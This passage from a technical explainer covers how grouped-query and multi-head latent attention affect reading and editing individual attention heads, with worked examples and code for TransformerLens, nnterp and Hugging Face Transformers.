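Changing a stored key affects every query head in the group, so an isolated edit to one head can't be used to predict the result. The same sharing limits methods that delete unimportant entries from the KV cache. *PeekKV* points out that deleting an entry frees memory only if none of the query heads in the group needs it. The effects of four isolated edits also may not add up to the effect of the group edit. Their contributions add up exactly in the layer's own output, but later layers respond to that output nonlinearly.

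Silencing a query head avoids these difficulties. Setting its z to zero has the same effect as zeroing its block of the output projection, so a change to the weights could produce the same result. The other heads in the group don't change.

### How TransformerLens handles the groups

TransformerLens is a Python library that provides named hooks inside open models. Its older class for loading models, HookedTransformer, treats grouped keys and values differently from its newer one, TransformerBridge.

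The older class stores the grouped weights but returns them as if every head had its own, according to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py* (2026), an annotated listing of the source code. For a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the stored key matrices have the shape 8 × 4,096 × 128. When a user asks for `W_K`, the code repeats each matrix four times and returns a tensor of shape 32 × 4,096 × 128. This tensor is a copy, so overwriting some of its entries does not change the model.

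The code repeats the keys only when it computes the scores, and the values only when it computes z. The tensors at `hook_k` and `hook_v` therefore have 8 heads, and by default an edit to one of these heads affects every query head in its group. With the option `ungroup_grouped_query_attention` on, the code computes keys and values from the repeated weights, so the tensors at these hooks have 32 heads. The unedited model still computes the same function, but a researcher can change head 5's copy alone. The keys and values then take four times as much memory.

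TransformerLens' `attn_in` option does not work with GQA. It gives each head its own editable copy of the residual stream, which feeds that head's query, key and value together, so it needs as many key-value heads as query heads. If the model has grouped heads, the check in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* stops with the message "Can't use attn_in with GroupedQueryAttention, please use split_qkv_input instead". `split_qkv_input` makes separate copies for queries, keys and values, so the number of copies can differ between them.

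The newer class's documentation is inconsistent about shapes. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.attention module* gives `W_K` and `W_V` one matrix per key-value head, which means 8 for Llama-3.1-8B. But TransformerLens' guide *Migrating to TransformerLens 3* gives them one matrix per query head and lists them among the features that need no migration. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* likewise gives the key and value hooks one entry per query head and does not mention GQA. This can't be right for Llama-3.1-8B, because these hooks read the output of the model's own key and value projections. Each projection outputs 1,024 numbers per token, which is enough for 8 heads of size 128 but not for 32.

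The difference can cause errors that go unnoticed. In a HookedTransformer layer, `W_K[5]` is a copy of key-value head 1, which query head 5 uses. With the shapes given on the bridge's attention page, `W_K[5]` is key-value head 5, which serves query heads 20 to 23. An old script that multiplies query and key matrices with the same index would pair query heads 1 to 7 with the wrong keys and raise an error only from head 8 on. Printing the shapes first shows which convention applies.

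There are smaller discrepancies as well:

- TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* offers `attn_in` without the old restriction on GQA, and lists no method for ungrouping.
- A helper function in the bridge's source code in TransformerLens reshapes key and value weights using the number of query heads, and ignores any error this causes.
- A comment in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* (2026) describes GQA as having fewer query and key heads than value heads. It should be fewer key and value heads than query heads.

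The missing ungrouping method matters because the next major version of TransformerLens will remove HookedTransformer, according to the project's *Model Tables*. Bridge users can still isolate a head through `hook_z`, which reads the input to the output projection.

### Do the heads in a group do the same work?

No one has yet tested this question directly in language models, though there is indirect evidence. A direct test would compare the attention patterns of heads in the same group with those of heads from different groups in the same layer, then silence the heads in each group one at a time.

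Shazeer's results suggest that heads with shared keys and values still learn usefully different attention patterns to some extent. If all of them had the same pattern, eight query heads would be no better than one. But Shazeer's small language model with eight query heads and one key-value head reached a perplexity of 30.2 (lower is better), compared with 31.2 for a model of the same size with a single ordinary head and 29.9 for full multi-head attention.

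*Beyond Uniform Query Distribution* (2024) reports contrary evidence. In vision transformers with GQA, heads in the same group had highly similar outputs, whereas ordinary multi-head attention showed no such clusters. But heads in a group average the same value vectors, so their outputs can be similar even if their attention patterns differ.

*ProxyAttn* (2025) used a few representative heads to estimate which parts of a long text matter to the others. On a benchmark with 128,000-token inputs, one representative was enough for all 32 heads of a Llama model, while a Qwen model with seven query heads per key-value head needed about four. The paper suggests that Qwen's larger groups may explain the difference. But the experiment never used more representatives than the model had key-value heads, and it measured benchmark performance, which could stay high even if heads within a group had rather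 different attention patterns.

Venkatesh (2026) makes the largest claim about GQA and interpretability. *Architecture, Not Scale* compares three Qwen2.5 models, which use GQA, with three Pythia models, which use ordinary multi-head attention. The task was to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. A single ablation did at least 80% of the possible damage in every Qwen2.5 model, while the same level of damage took two to five ablations in the Pythia models. Venkatesh concluded that GQA concentrates a model's mechanisms in very few heads and so makes large models easier to study.

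But the two counts use different units. As Venkatesh notes in an appendix, ablating one key-value head disables every query head that shares it, which is six or seven heads in these Qwen2.5 models. The ranking of heads is consistent with this: in each of the three models, the five "heads" with the largest effects all belong to one group. Counted in query heads, this task took six or seven ablations in the Qwen2.5 models, more than in the Pythia models. The change of unit can't explain the results on factual recall, where it took 50 to 135 ablations in Pythia, for facts that all three Pythia models could recall, and again one in Qwen2.5. GQA may not be the cause of that difference either, because the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. And since each ablation removed a whole group, the experiment can't show whether the effect came from one of its query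 heads or all of them.

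## Multi-head latent attention: keys and values rebuilt from one vector

In multi-head latent attention (MLA), a layer compresses each token into one short vector, the latent, and can rebuild every head's keys and values from it. Unlike in GQA, each head has its own keys and values, but the server stores only the latent and one small extra key. DeepSeek introduced MLA in its V2 model and kept it in DeepSeek-V3. While V3 generates text, servers usually don't form each head's keys, because they can compute attention without them.

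### From one token to 128 keys

DeepSeek (2024) gives the formulas in its technical report on V3. For token j, the layer multiplies the residual-stream vector $x_j$ by a down-projection matrix, which reduces 7,168 numbers to 512, and normalises the result. This is the latent $c_j$. Each head h has two up-projection matrices, which turn the latent into that head's key and value:

$$c_j = \text{norm}(W_{DKV}\,x_j), \qquad k^{C,h}_j = W_{UK}^h\,c_j, \qquad v^h_j = W_{UV}^h\,c_j$$

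The letter C marks the content part of the key. The layer computes a separate position key directly from $x_j$, and the position-dependent rotation applies to this part of the key only. All heads use the same position key:

$$k^R_j = \text{rotate}_j(W_{KR}\,x_j)$$

Queries pass through a latent of their own, with 1,536 numbers. This doesn't shrink the KV cache, since servers don't store queries, but it saves memory during training. Every head has its own content query and its own position query:

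$$c^Q_i = \text{norm}(W_{DQ}\,x_i), \qquad q^{C,h}_i = W_{UQ}^h\,c^Q_i, \qquad q^{R,h}_i = \text{rotate}_i(W_{QR}^h\,c^Q_i)$$

The score is the sum of a content product and a position product, divided by the square root of the two lengths together (128 + 64 = 192):

$$S^h_{ij} = \frac{q^{C,h}_i \cdot k^{C,h}_j + q^{R,h}_i \cdot k^R_j}{\sqrt{192}}$$

The softmax and the weighted sum of values then work as in any other head. For one token in one layer of V3, the sizes are:

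| Quantity | Numbers per token | In the KV cache? |
|---|---|---|
| Latent | 512 | Yes |
| Position key, shared by all heads | 64 | Yes |
| Query latent | 1,536 | No |
| Queries | 128 × 192 = 24,576 | No |
| Keys, each with a copy of the position key | 128 × 192 = 24,576 | No |
| Values | 128 × 128 = 16,384 | No |
| Head outputs z | 128 × 128 = 16,384 | No |

The server stores 576 numbers per token and layer. Full keys and values would take 40,960, or 71 times as many. Raschka's *llm architecture gallery diff tool* lists the cache for all 61 layers at 68.6 KiB per token. At 16,384 tokens this comes to 1.07 GiB, about half as much as Llama-3.1-8B needs with GQA, although V3 has more than 80 times as many parameters. With full keys and values, the cache would take 76 GiB.

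When recomputing scores, it is safer to take the scaling factor from the model's code than to assume 1/√192. DeepSeek extended V3's context from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, which changes the rotation of the position part and adds another scaling factor.

### Two ways to compute the same head

The straightforward way to run MLA is to rebuild the keys and values of every head and pass them to an ordinary attention kernel. The alternative uses the fact that a matrix can move from one side of a dot product to the other:

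$$q^{C,h}_i \cdot (W_{UK}^h\,c_j) = \big((W_{UK}^h)^\top q^{C,h}_i\big) \cdot c_j$$

The vector in the large brackets is the absorbed query. It has 512 numbers, and its dot product with the stored latent is the content product. The server computes the absorbed query once per head and never forms the head's keys.

The values allow the same rearrangement. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) writes it out for a version of MLA without the position key, which makes no difference here because that key affects only the weights:

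$$z^h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,W_{UV}^h\,c_j = W_{UV}^h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,c_j = W_{UV}^h\,y^h_i$$

The kernel averages latents instead of values. Its result $y^h_i$, a vector of 512 numbers, is the head's output in latent space, and one matrix multiplication turns it into the usual z.

An invented head shows that the two forms agree. The prompt is again "Ann saw Ann", and the latent, the content part and the position part have two numbers each, so the divisor is √4 = 2. The last token has the content query (1, 1), and the head's up-projections are

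$$W_{UK} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_{UV} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

The absorbed query is (2, 1). Assume position products of 0, 1 and 3:

| Token | Latent | Rebuilt key | Content product | Position product | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ann" | (2, 0) | (2, 2) | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.245 |
| "saw" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.090 |
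| second "Ann" | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.665 |

Multiplying (1, 1) by the rebuilt keys gives the same content products as multiplying (2, 1) by the latents. The rebuilt values are (2, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 2), and their weighted average is z = (1.910, 1.511). Averaging the latents gives y = (1.155, 0.755), and multiplying that by $W_{UV}$ gives the same z.

The layer keeps position in a separate 64-number key so that the server can absorb the up-projection matrix into the query. If the layer rotated the content keys, there would be a rotation between the query and the up-projection matrix. That rotation would depend on the distance between the two tokens, so the server would need a different absorbed query for every distance.

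### What servers run in prefill and in decode

Yüzügüler, Çelik and colleagues (2025), in *TyphoonMLA*, compared the multiplications and memory reads in the two forms, which they call naive and absorb. For each pair of a query token and an earlier token, V3's heads need 40,960 multiplications in the rebuilt (naive) form and 139,264 in the absorbed form, 3.4 times as many. But the absorbed form reads only 576 numbers per earlier token from main memory, compared with 40,960 for the rebuilt form.

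In prefill, thousands of queries use each rebuilt key, so arithmetic is the bottleneck and rebuilding is worthwhile. In decode, each sequence usually has one new query, and memory traffic is the bottleneck. vLLM therefore rebuilds keys and values in prefill and absorbs the up-projection in decode. It calls these paths `forward_mha` and `forward_mqa`, because the kernel computes the absorbed form as multi-query attention with a single key-value head.

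| | Prefill, rebuilt form | Decode, absorbed form |
|---|---|---|
| Per-head keys and values | In main memory for a short time | Never formed |
| Kernel returns, per head and token | z, 128 numbers | y, 512 numbers |
| z first exists | When the kernel finishes | After the value up-projection |

A hook on the input to the output projection reads z in both phases, if hooks run at all. A hook on the kernel's output would read vectors of different lengths in the two phases, and only those from prefill would be z. Some vLLM configurations convert z to an 8-bit or 4-bit format before the output projection, so a hook on the projection's input reads the converted version.

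Rebuilding one layer's keys and values for 128,000 tokens would take almost 10 GiB of memory, so vLLM rebuilds the cached part of a long prompt in chunks. The kernel returns an output and a log-sum-exp, L, for each chunk, and a further step merges them. A tool that used one chunk's L for the whole row would report attention weights that are too high. The correct L is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the chunks' L values.

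A researcher can't assume that per-head keys are always present in prefill or always absent in decode. vLLM's code for sparse attention, in which a query attends to only some earlier tokens, has no rebuilt form and uses the absorbed one in prefill too. Yüzügüler and colleagues combine the two forms during decode. When many requests begin with the same text, such as a long system prompt, their kernel stores full keys and values for the shared text and latents for the rest, then merges the two results using L. It processed up to 3.24 times as many tokens per second in attention on GPUs.

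The two forms are equal in exact arithmetic but round at different points, so an attention pattern recomputed from rebuilt keys will differ slightly from the one a server used in decode. The gap can be larger on AMD GPUs, where vLLM can convert the absorbed up-projection matrices to 8 or 4 bits. To reproduce such a server's decode faithfully, a researcher needs those converted matrices and the latents at their cached precision, which may also be 8 bits.

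### Reading a pattern and editing a latent

Every MLA head still has its own attention pattern, because it has its own query and key up-projection. V3 has 128 patterns in each of its 61 layers. Looking up the number of key-value heads in software may give a different impression, because vLLM registers an MLA layer with one key-value head of size 576.

The more efficient way to recompute a pattern depends on how much of it the researcher wants. For a single row in one head, the absorbed form needs 65,536 multiplications to prepare the query and 576 for each earlier token, while rebuilding the keys needs 65,536 for every earlier token. For the full pattern of a long prompt, rebuilding is more efficient, because preparing all the keys takes as many multiplications as preparing all the absorbed queries, and each score then takes 192 instead of 576.

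MLA differs most from GQA in editing. Changing one latent alters the content keys and values of all 128 heads. Suppose the invented layer has another head whose absorbed query is (0, 2) and whose position query is zero. A researcher replaces the latent of the first "Ann", (2, 0), with (0, 2). The first head's weight on that token falls from 0.245 to 0.107, and the other head's weight rises from 0.155 to 0.576. The token's value in the first head also changes, from (2, 0) to (2, 4). Under GQA a researcher can patch a stored key without changing the stored value, but under MLA both come from the same latent, so editing them separately requires two copies of it, one for the scores and one for the values.

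Unless the heads' matrices overlap, no change to the latent can affect head 5 and leave all the others alone. Keeping one other head's key and value fixed imposes 256 linear conditions on the change, and keeping two heads fixed imposes 512. The latent has only 512 numbers, so without overlap no nonzero change satisfies the conditions for even two heads, and V3 has 127 other heads to keep fixed.

To test one head, a researcher has to intervene after the up-projection. In the rebuilt form, this means replacing that head's key or value. The absorbed form has no per-head key to replace, but the edit's effect on the score is easy to compute, and the formulas given for GQA can then be used to compute the new z from the changed score or value. Editing one head's keys is less artificial in MLA than in GQA, where no weights could produce the same result. Each MLA head has its own $W_{UK}$, so on a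 prompt of up to 512 tokens, changing that matrix could normally produce exactly the edited content keys.

The position key is the exception, since all heads use the same one. Editing it changes every head's pattern but none of the values.

Because each score is the sum of a content product and a position product, a researcher can examine how much a head attends by content and how much by position. In the invented head, the content products alone would give weights of 0.547, 0.122 and 0.331, with the largest on the first "Ann". Adding the position products moves most of the attention to the second "Ann". The two parts add up exactly in the scores but not in the weights, because the softmax turns the sum into a product of exponentials.

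The labels are also only approximate. The layer computes the position key from the residual stream, so the key can carry information about the word as well as its position. The latent comes from the same residual stream, so it may contain position information added by earlier layers. *PatternKV* (2025), a paper on compressing the KV cache, found that the position part of the cached keys in DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat had much larger magnitudes than the rest. This doesn't mean that position dominates the scores, because they also depend on the queries.

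The weight products that Elhage and colleagues used to describe a head still work here, with one change. A head's value path is $W_O^h W_{UV}^h W_{DKV}$, but the layer normalises the latent between $W_{DKV}$ and $W_{UV}^h$. This normalisation multiplies the latent by learned gains, which a researcher can include in the product, and divides it by a number that differs from token to token. Because the product leaves out that number, it gives the direction of what a head moves from a token, but not the amount.

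### MLAAttentionBridge in TransformerLens

TransformerLens has a separate component for these layers, MLAAttentionBridge. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.mla_attention module*, it carries out the layer's computation step by step and places a hook at each stage:

| Hook | What it exposes |
|---|---|
| `hook_q_latent`, `hook_kv_latent` | The query latent, and the latent for keys and values |
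| `hook_rot_q`, `hook_rot_k` | The position parts after rotation |
| `hook_q`, `hook_k`, `hook_v` | Complete queries, keys and values as they enter attention |
| `hook_attn_scores`, `hook_pattern` | Scores before the softmax, and weights after it |
| `hook_z` | Head outputs, at the input to the output projection |

A researcher can therefore edit all heads at once by changing `hook_kv_latent`, or a single head by changing its entry in `hook_k`. Before patching latents, it helps to check whether `hook_kv_latent` comes before or after the normalisation, because the layer would rescale an edit made before normalisation.

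The component has no `W_Q`, `W_K` or `W_V`, because no single matrix leads from the residual stream to a head's query, key or value. Users have to take the weights from submodules such as `q_a_proj` (the down-projection for queries) and `q_b_proj` (the up-projection). One matrix, `kv_b_proj`, holds the key and value up-projections, arranged head by head. Its first 128 rows belong to head 0's key and the next 128 to head 0's value. A script that took the top half of the matrix for keys and the bottom half for values would mix up almost all the heads.

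Hooks on the separate inputs to queries, keys and values are also missing. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block module*, this is because keys and values share one entry point, so no single place holds "the input that becomes the key". Older experiments that patched those inputs, such as changing the input to only a layer's keys, must be redesigned for MLA.

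The main idea of the new TransformerLens is to wrap Hugging Face's own code, using TransformerBridge, instead of reimplementing every model as the older HookedTransformer did. The migration guide describes any divergence from Hugging Face's version as a hidden source of bugs. The MLA component is a partial exception, because it calls Hugging Face's submodules for the projections, and so uses the original weights, but has its own code for the steps in between. A mistake in splitting a vector, rotating the position part, scaling the scores or applying the mask would produce attention patterns that look plausible but are wrong. The same could happen if Hugging Face changed its version and TransformerLens was not updated to match.

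Reimplementing the attention code gives users access to the scores and the pattern, which plain hooks can't reach. The latents, the rebuilt content keys and values, and z all cross module boundaries in Hugging Face's model, so an ordinary PyTorch hook can read or replace them without any reimplemented code. Hooks are therefore the safer choice for patching latents or silencing heads. For work on patterns, it is sensible to run the same prompt through the unmodified model and compare z layer by layer.

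Small differences matter more than usual in these models. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model in which a router picks 8 of 256 subnetworks for each token in 58 of the 61 layers. A rounding error can change that choice and so grow into a much larger error. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a test on Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model without MLA. In 16-bit precision, the absolute errors in the model's final outputs had a standard deviation of about 0.002. The error could well be different in V3, which has many more layers and experts. *Special Cases* suggests using higher precision and leaving the weights unprocessed. The bridge leaves them unprocessed by default.

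The component may also match Hugging Face but not a server, because it works with rebuilt keys, while vLLM would use the absorbed form for every generated token. Like other unfused attention, it has to store the scores and the pattern. With 128 heads, one layer's pattern for 16,384 tokens takes 64 GiB at two bytes per entry, four times as much as in Llama-3.1-8B.

Size is a more immediate obstacle. TransformerLens's `transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.deepseek_v3` module covers DeepSeek-V3 and the related R1. V3's weights alone take 1.34 TB in 16-bit precision, which requires at least 17 GPUs with 80 GB each. According to TransformerLens's migration guide, the bridge's loading function no longer has the old option for splitting a model across several GPUs, and the developers are still working out a replacement. Users can pass in a Hugging Face model they have already loaded,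 which may get around this.

### Experiments on heads and latents

Interpretability research on MLA has only just started. S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) describe *Through the Bottleneck* as the first study to look inside the latent. Their model has 114 million parameters, 24 layers with 8 heads each, and a latent of 128 numbers. They trained it on web text, code and mathematics, then on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. They ran all their experiments on the final model, using stories of this kind as input.

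S and colleagues sorted the 192 heads by their attention patterns on 50 passages of 64 tokens. Some heads attended almost entirely to the previous token, and the clearest example gave it 97% of its attention. Five were induction heads, which attend to whatever followed an earlier copy of the current token, which lets the model continue a repeated phrase. All five were in layer 12, whereas earlier research on ordinary attention had found induction heads in several layers. S and colleagues suggest that the shared latent forces these heads into the same layer.

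That explanation is incomplete because heads share a latent only within a layer, so sharing doesn't stop another layer from forming an induction head. S and colleagues had no ordinary model of the same size and training to compare with, and they trained only one MLA model, so the clustering could be an accident of that run. The induction scores were also modest, between 0.19 and 0.25. They didn't silence any of the heads, so the labels are based only on attention patterns.

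Their most useful result for head-level work concerns what the latent contains. They trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to recover properties of a token either from the latent or from the full residual stream. In layer 12 the accuracies were:

| Property | From the latent | From the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the token refers to a character | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Part of speech (7 classes) | 89.1% | 97.5% |
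| Which token it is | 73.4% | 96.5% |
| Position in the passage (16 classes) | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Which token comes next | 19.7% | 40.1% |

The latent retains some information about position, although S and colleagues conclude that it represents only content. A probe on the latent gets 21.7% of positions right, compared with 6.25% for guessing and only 37.2% for a probe on the residual stream. A nonlinear probe might find more. The perfect match on characters is also weak evidence for their conclusion, because if few tokens refer to characters, a probe could do well by always answering no. In this model, the content part of a score is probably mostly about content, but it may still depend partly on position.

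S and colleagues also measured how much of the latent the model uses by counting the dimensions that account for 99% of the squared singular values of the down-projection matrix. The average was 59 of 128, with a range from 44 in layer 6 to 88 in layer 15. They take this as a sign that a smaller latent would be enough for most layers. But the singular values describe the matrix, not the vectors that pass through it, and the up-projections can amplify a direction that looks weak in the down-projection. They did not train a model with smaller latents.

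In their last experiment, S and colleagues added noise to the embeddings of three early tokens and recorded how much each layer's latents changed. They multiplied this change by the drop in the probability of the correct next token. Layer 15 scored highest, and layer 12, which contains all the induction heads, scored half as much. They claim only a correlation. The drop is a single number for the whole run, so it can't show which layer caused the drop, and when the probability didn't drop, every layer scored zero.

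S and colleagues leave ordinary patching, in which the clean latent of one layer is put back into the noisy run, to future work. They note that their model is more than 5,800 times smaller than V3. Their formulas also differ from DeepSeek's by giving each head its own position key. So none of their results settles how heads divide the work in a large MLA model.

### Which models use MLA

Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts MLA or a close variant in 24 of 101 models, and GQA or a relative in 65. The MLA group includes DeepSeek's models since V3, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and K3, Zhipu's GLM-5 series, Mistral Large 3 and Mistral Small 4, several Ling models and a preview of Tencent's Hy4. Models in the same family can use different types of attention. The full GLM-4.7 uses GQA, but the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash uses MLA, according to NVIDIA's *GLM-4.7 and GLM-4.7-Flash*. With about 30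 billion parameters, the Flash model is far more practical for experiments than DeepSeek-V3.

Some of these models don't have a softmax pattern in every layer. Kimi K3 and Ling 3.0 Flash combine MLA with linear attention layers, which carry a running summary of the text and compute no softmax over earlier tokens. GLM-5.4, from November 2026, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice for each token, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. A head in those layers has two patterns, one for each pass, and its attention in the second pass includes a sliding window of 128 tokens. Identifying a pattern in those layers therefore requires the pass number as well as the layer and head numbers.

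DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps MLA but adds a small indexer that selects a limited number of earlier tokens for each query, so a head's pattern contains scores only for those tokens. DeepSeek V4 uses compressed forms of attention, in which a column of the pattern may no longer correspond to a single token.

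## Switching back to unfused attention: Hugging Face, nnterp and TransformerLens

The simplest way to see an attention pattern is to load the model with eager attention, which takes one argument in Transformers, Hugging Face's library of open-model code. Eager attention makes every head readable and, with the right tool, editable, but the model runs more slowly and rounds a little differently.

### How Transformers chooses an attention function

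Models in Transformers pass their queries, keys and values to an interchangeable attention function, which the user selects with the argument `attn_implementation`. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* lists the main options. The default is `sdpa`, a PyTorch function that picks the fastest available kernel on Nvidia GPUs, so a user who has not changed the setting will usually be running a fused kernel. `flash_attention_2` and `flash_attention_3` call the FlashAttention-2 and FlashAttention-3 kernels directly. The unfused option is `eager`, which Hugging Face's *Attention Interface* describes as simple matrix multiplication without any optimization.

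A model can also change its attention function after loading:

```python
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B", attn_implementation="sdpa")
# generate text at normal speed, then:
model.set_attn_implementation("eager")
# run the finished text through the model once and read the patterns
```

This order of work saves a lot of time. Earlier tokens can't attend to later ones, so a single eager pass over the prompt and response gives the same attention rows that decoding would have produced, apart from rounding. This works only for reading, because an edit meant to influence the response has to be active while the model generates it.

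Switching attention functions can cause errors if the mask, the table that hides later tokens, is in the wrong format. Users can supply their own mask, for instance to block one token from attending to another in every head. SDPA accepts either true/false values or numbers. Eager attention adds the mask to the scores, so it needs 0 for a visible token and minus infinity for a hidden one. Given a true/false mask, PyTorch adds 1 for true and 0 for false, which hides nothing. The model then attends to later tokens, but each row of its attention patterns still sums to one.

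The same failure can occur with a custom attention function. Transformers lets users register one, and it may return weights along with the output. For example, a researcher could call SDPA for the output and compute the pattern separately for two heads of interest. But Hugging Face warns that unless a mask function is registered under the same name, Transformers passes no mask, and the restrictions on attention can disappear without an error. The quickest check is to see whether every weight on a later token is zero.

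### What happens when a user asks for weights

Users usually get attention weights by passing `output_attentions=True`. With eager attention, the model returns one tensor per layer, of shape batch × heads × n × n. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, these tensors contain the weights after the softmax, which the heads use to average the values.

When a user requests attention weights from a model running a fused function, the result depends on the version of Transformers. In 2024, according to Hugging Face's *Add support for sdpa*, the library printed a warning and fell back to eager attention, which was slower but returned the pattern. Other releases have stopped with an error. With the current SDPA function, the model runs at full speed, but the function returns `None` instead of the weights and logs a one-time warning with advice to switch to eager attention.

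Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs* explains that the library collects attention weights by attaching a hook to every attention module and taking the module's second output. If the attention function returns no weights, the hook collects none. Replacing the second output changes the weights the user sees but not the model's answer, because the module has already multiplied the original weights by the values.

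Transformers also drops every `None` entry when a script treats the model's output as a tuple. A script that picks outputs by position and expects the attention weights last may therefore receive the hidden states (the residual stream after each layer) instead. Accessing `outputs.attentions` by name avoids this.

Memory is also a limit, because `output_attentions=True` keeps every layer's pattern until the run ends. For Llama-3.1-8B at 16,384 tokens, that takes the full 512 GiB. Collecting smaller outputs can also exhaust memory. Yu and colleagues used the built-in options of Hugging Face's `generate()` to collect only hidden states and output scores, and ran out of memory on an 80 GB GPU at a batch size of 64 because the data stayed on the GPU until the whole batch had finished.

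### Editing a pattern with nnterp

To change what a head attends to, a researcher has to edit the attention pattern after the softmax and before the multiplication by the values. NNsight, a library that runs a researcher's own code during a model's forward pass, makes this possible. Its source feature gives access to a module's intermediate variables, which ordinary PyTorch hooks can't access.

*nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) is a thin wrapper around NNsight that gives corresponding parts of different models the same names. For example, it uses `layers` for both GPT-2's `transformer.h` and Llama's `model.layers`. Loading a model with `enable_attention_probs=True` selects eager attention and lets the user read and edit each layer's attention pattern.

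This code stops head 3 in layer 5 of GPT-2 from attending to the first token:

```python
model = StandardizedTransformer("gpt2", enable_attention_probs=True)

with model.trace("Ann saw Ann"):
    pattern = model.attention_probabilities[5]
    pattern[:, 3, 1:, 0] = 0
    pattern /= pattern.sum(dim=-1, keepdim=True)
    logits = model.logits.save()
```

The four indices stand for the prompt in the batch, the head, the token doing the attending and the token it attends to. The division rescales each row to sum to one. With the invented pattern from the first section, the edit would look like this if it included the first row:

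| Token doing the attending | Before | First "Ann" set to zero | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ann" | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 ÷ 0 |
| "saw" | 0.119, 0.881, 0 | 0, 0.881, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| second "Ann" | 0.844, 0.042, 0.114 | 0, 0.042, 0.114 | 0, 0.269, 0.731 |

The first token can attend only to itself, so zeroing that weight leaves nothing in its row to rescale. The `1:` in the code skips the row for this reason. The example in nnterp's *Advanced Features* doesn't skip it, and zeroes the first column for every row and every head of layer 5 before dividing. On an ordinary GPT-2 prompt, this produces an undefined number (NaN) at the first token. In layer 6, every other token computes a score with that token's key, so the NaN spreads to the whole output.

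Rescaling isn't always what the researcher wants, either. It gives the same result as setting the blocked score to minus infinity, so the freed attention goes to the other tokens. If a head is effectively off, with 0.98 of its attention on the first token, blocking that token and rescaling multiplies all the other weights by 50, and the head now writes to the residual stream at full strength. Without rescaling, the edit would remove only the first token's contribution, which is close to nothing if its value vector is small. The edit without rescaling is therefore the better test of whether the head was moving information from the first token. Rescaling measures what the head would do if it had to attend elsewhere.

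NNsight's source feature also helps with grouped-query attention. In Transformers' eager code, the function `repeat_kv` copies each shared key and value for each query head that uses it, before the scores are computed. Editing one head's copy affects only that head, so a researcher can isolate head 5 in Llama-3.1-8B without computing its new output by hand.

All of this depends on the exact wording of Hugging Face's code. Dumas warns that nnterp's access to the attention pattern breaks if a new release renames the attention variable. The command `model.attention_probabilities.print_source()` shows the code around the point where nnterp reads the pattern, so users can see what they are editing. Dumas tested 26 model classes, none of which uses MLA, and access to the pattern did not yet work for four of them.

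### What the load-time tests catch

When a user loads a model, nnterp checks that modules return tensors of the expected shape, that each row of the attention pattern sums to one, that an edit changes the model's output, and that skipping a layer doesn't let information flow from later tokens to earlier ones.

The row test would catch a hook that reads scores instead of weights, and the edit test would catch one that reads a copy. But a pattern computed without a mask would pass both. The row test can also reject a correct hook for a model like OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, which adds a learned extra term to each softmax denominator, so its visible weights sum to less than one. This may be partly why GPT-OSS is among the four unfinished classes. For the same reason, an edit to a GPT-OSS pattern shouldn't rescale the rows to sum to one.

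Before Transformers 4.54, layers in Llama and Qwen returned a tuple whose first element held the hidden states, and many scripts used `output[0]` to get them. From 4.54 on, these layers returned the tensor itself, so `output[0]` was the first prompt in the batch. The scripts often kept running but gave wrong results. Dumas reports that nnterp's shape tests caught the change on the day of the release.

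### Reimplementing a model or wrapping it

TransformerLens originally avoided this dependence on Hugging Face's code by using its own. Its older class, HookedTransformer, loads a model's weights into a single general transformer with hooks at every layer's attention scores and pattern, so the same script works for every supported model. But someone had to fit each new architecture into this code, which Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls the library's biggest pain point. Version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families.

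As with MLAAttentionBridge's attention code, a mistake in such a reimplementation can go unnoticed because the model may still write fluent text and produce plausible attention patterns.

TransformerLens 3.0, released in April 2026, instead uses the class TransformerBridge to wrap Hugging Face's implementation. Each architecture needs only an adapter that maps Hugging Face's modules to their roles. The release supported 48 architectures and 9,000 models. The attention pattern keeps its old hook name, such as `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` for the first layer, and the hook still works only if the model computes attention unfused.

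Wrapping removes most of the risk of running a different model, but the adapter can still attach a hook to the wrong tensor. The TransformerLens developers compare every adapter's outputs with the original model's. This test can miss a mislabeled hook, because a wrapped model mostly runs the original code and will produce the right output anyway. Hooks are therefore worth testing separately with an edit whose effect is known. For example, zeroing every head's output in a layer should leave only a constant as that layer's attention output.

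Wrapped models also inherit Hugging Face's bugs. Version 5 of Transformers stopped returning attention weights for the image-text model CLIP. Users who asked for them got `None` until transformers' *Fix CLIPOutput attentions not being returned* added the missing fields. If a user builds a model by hand and swaps in a different attention class, the hooks that collect attention weights may still target the old class and never fire. New releases come quickly (Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) dates version 5.22.0 to 29 October), so a paper that reports attention patterns should give the exact version.

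The two TransformerLens classes can disagree even when both are correct. HookedTransformer rewrites the weights by default in ways that leave the normal output unchanged. The bridge leaves them alone unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. One of these rewrites matters for anyone who edits heads. Some models, including GPT-2, add a fixed vector b to every value. For a row of weights that sums to s, the head output is

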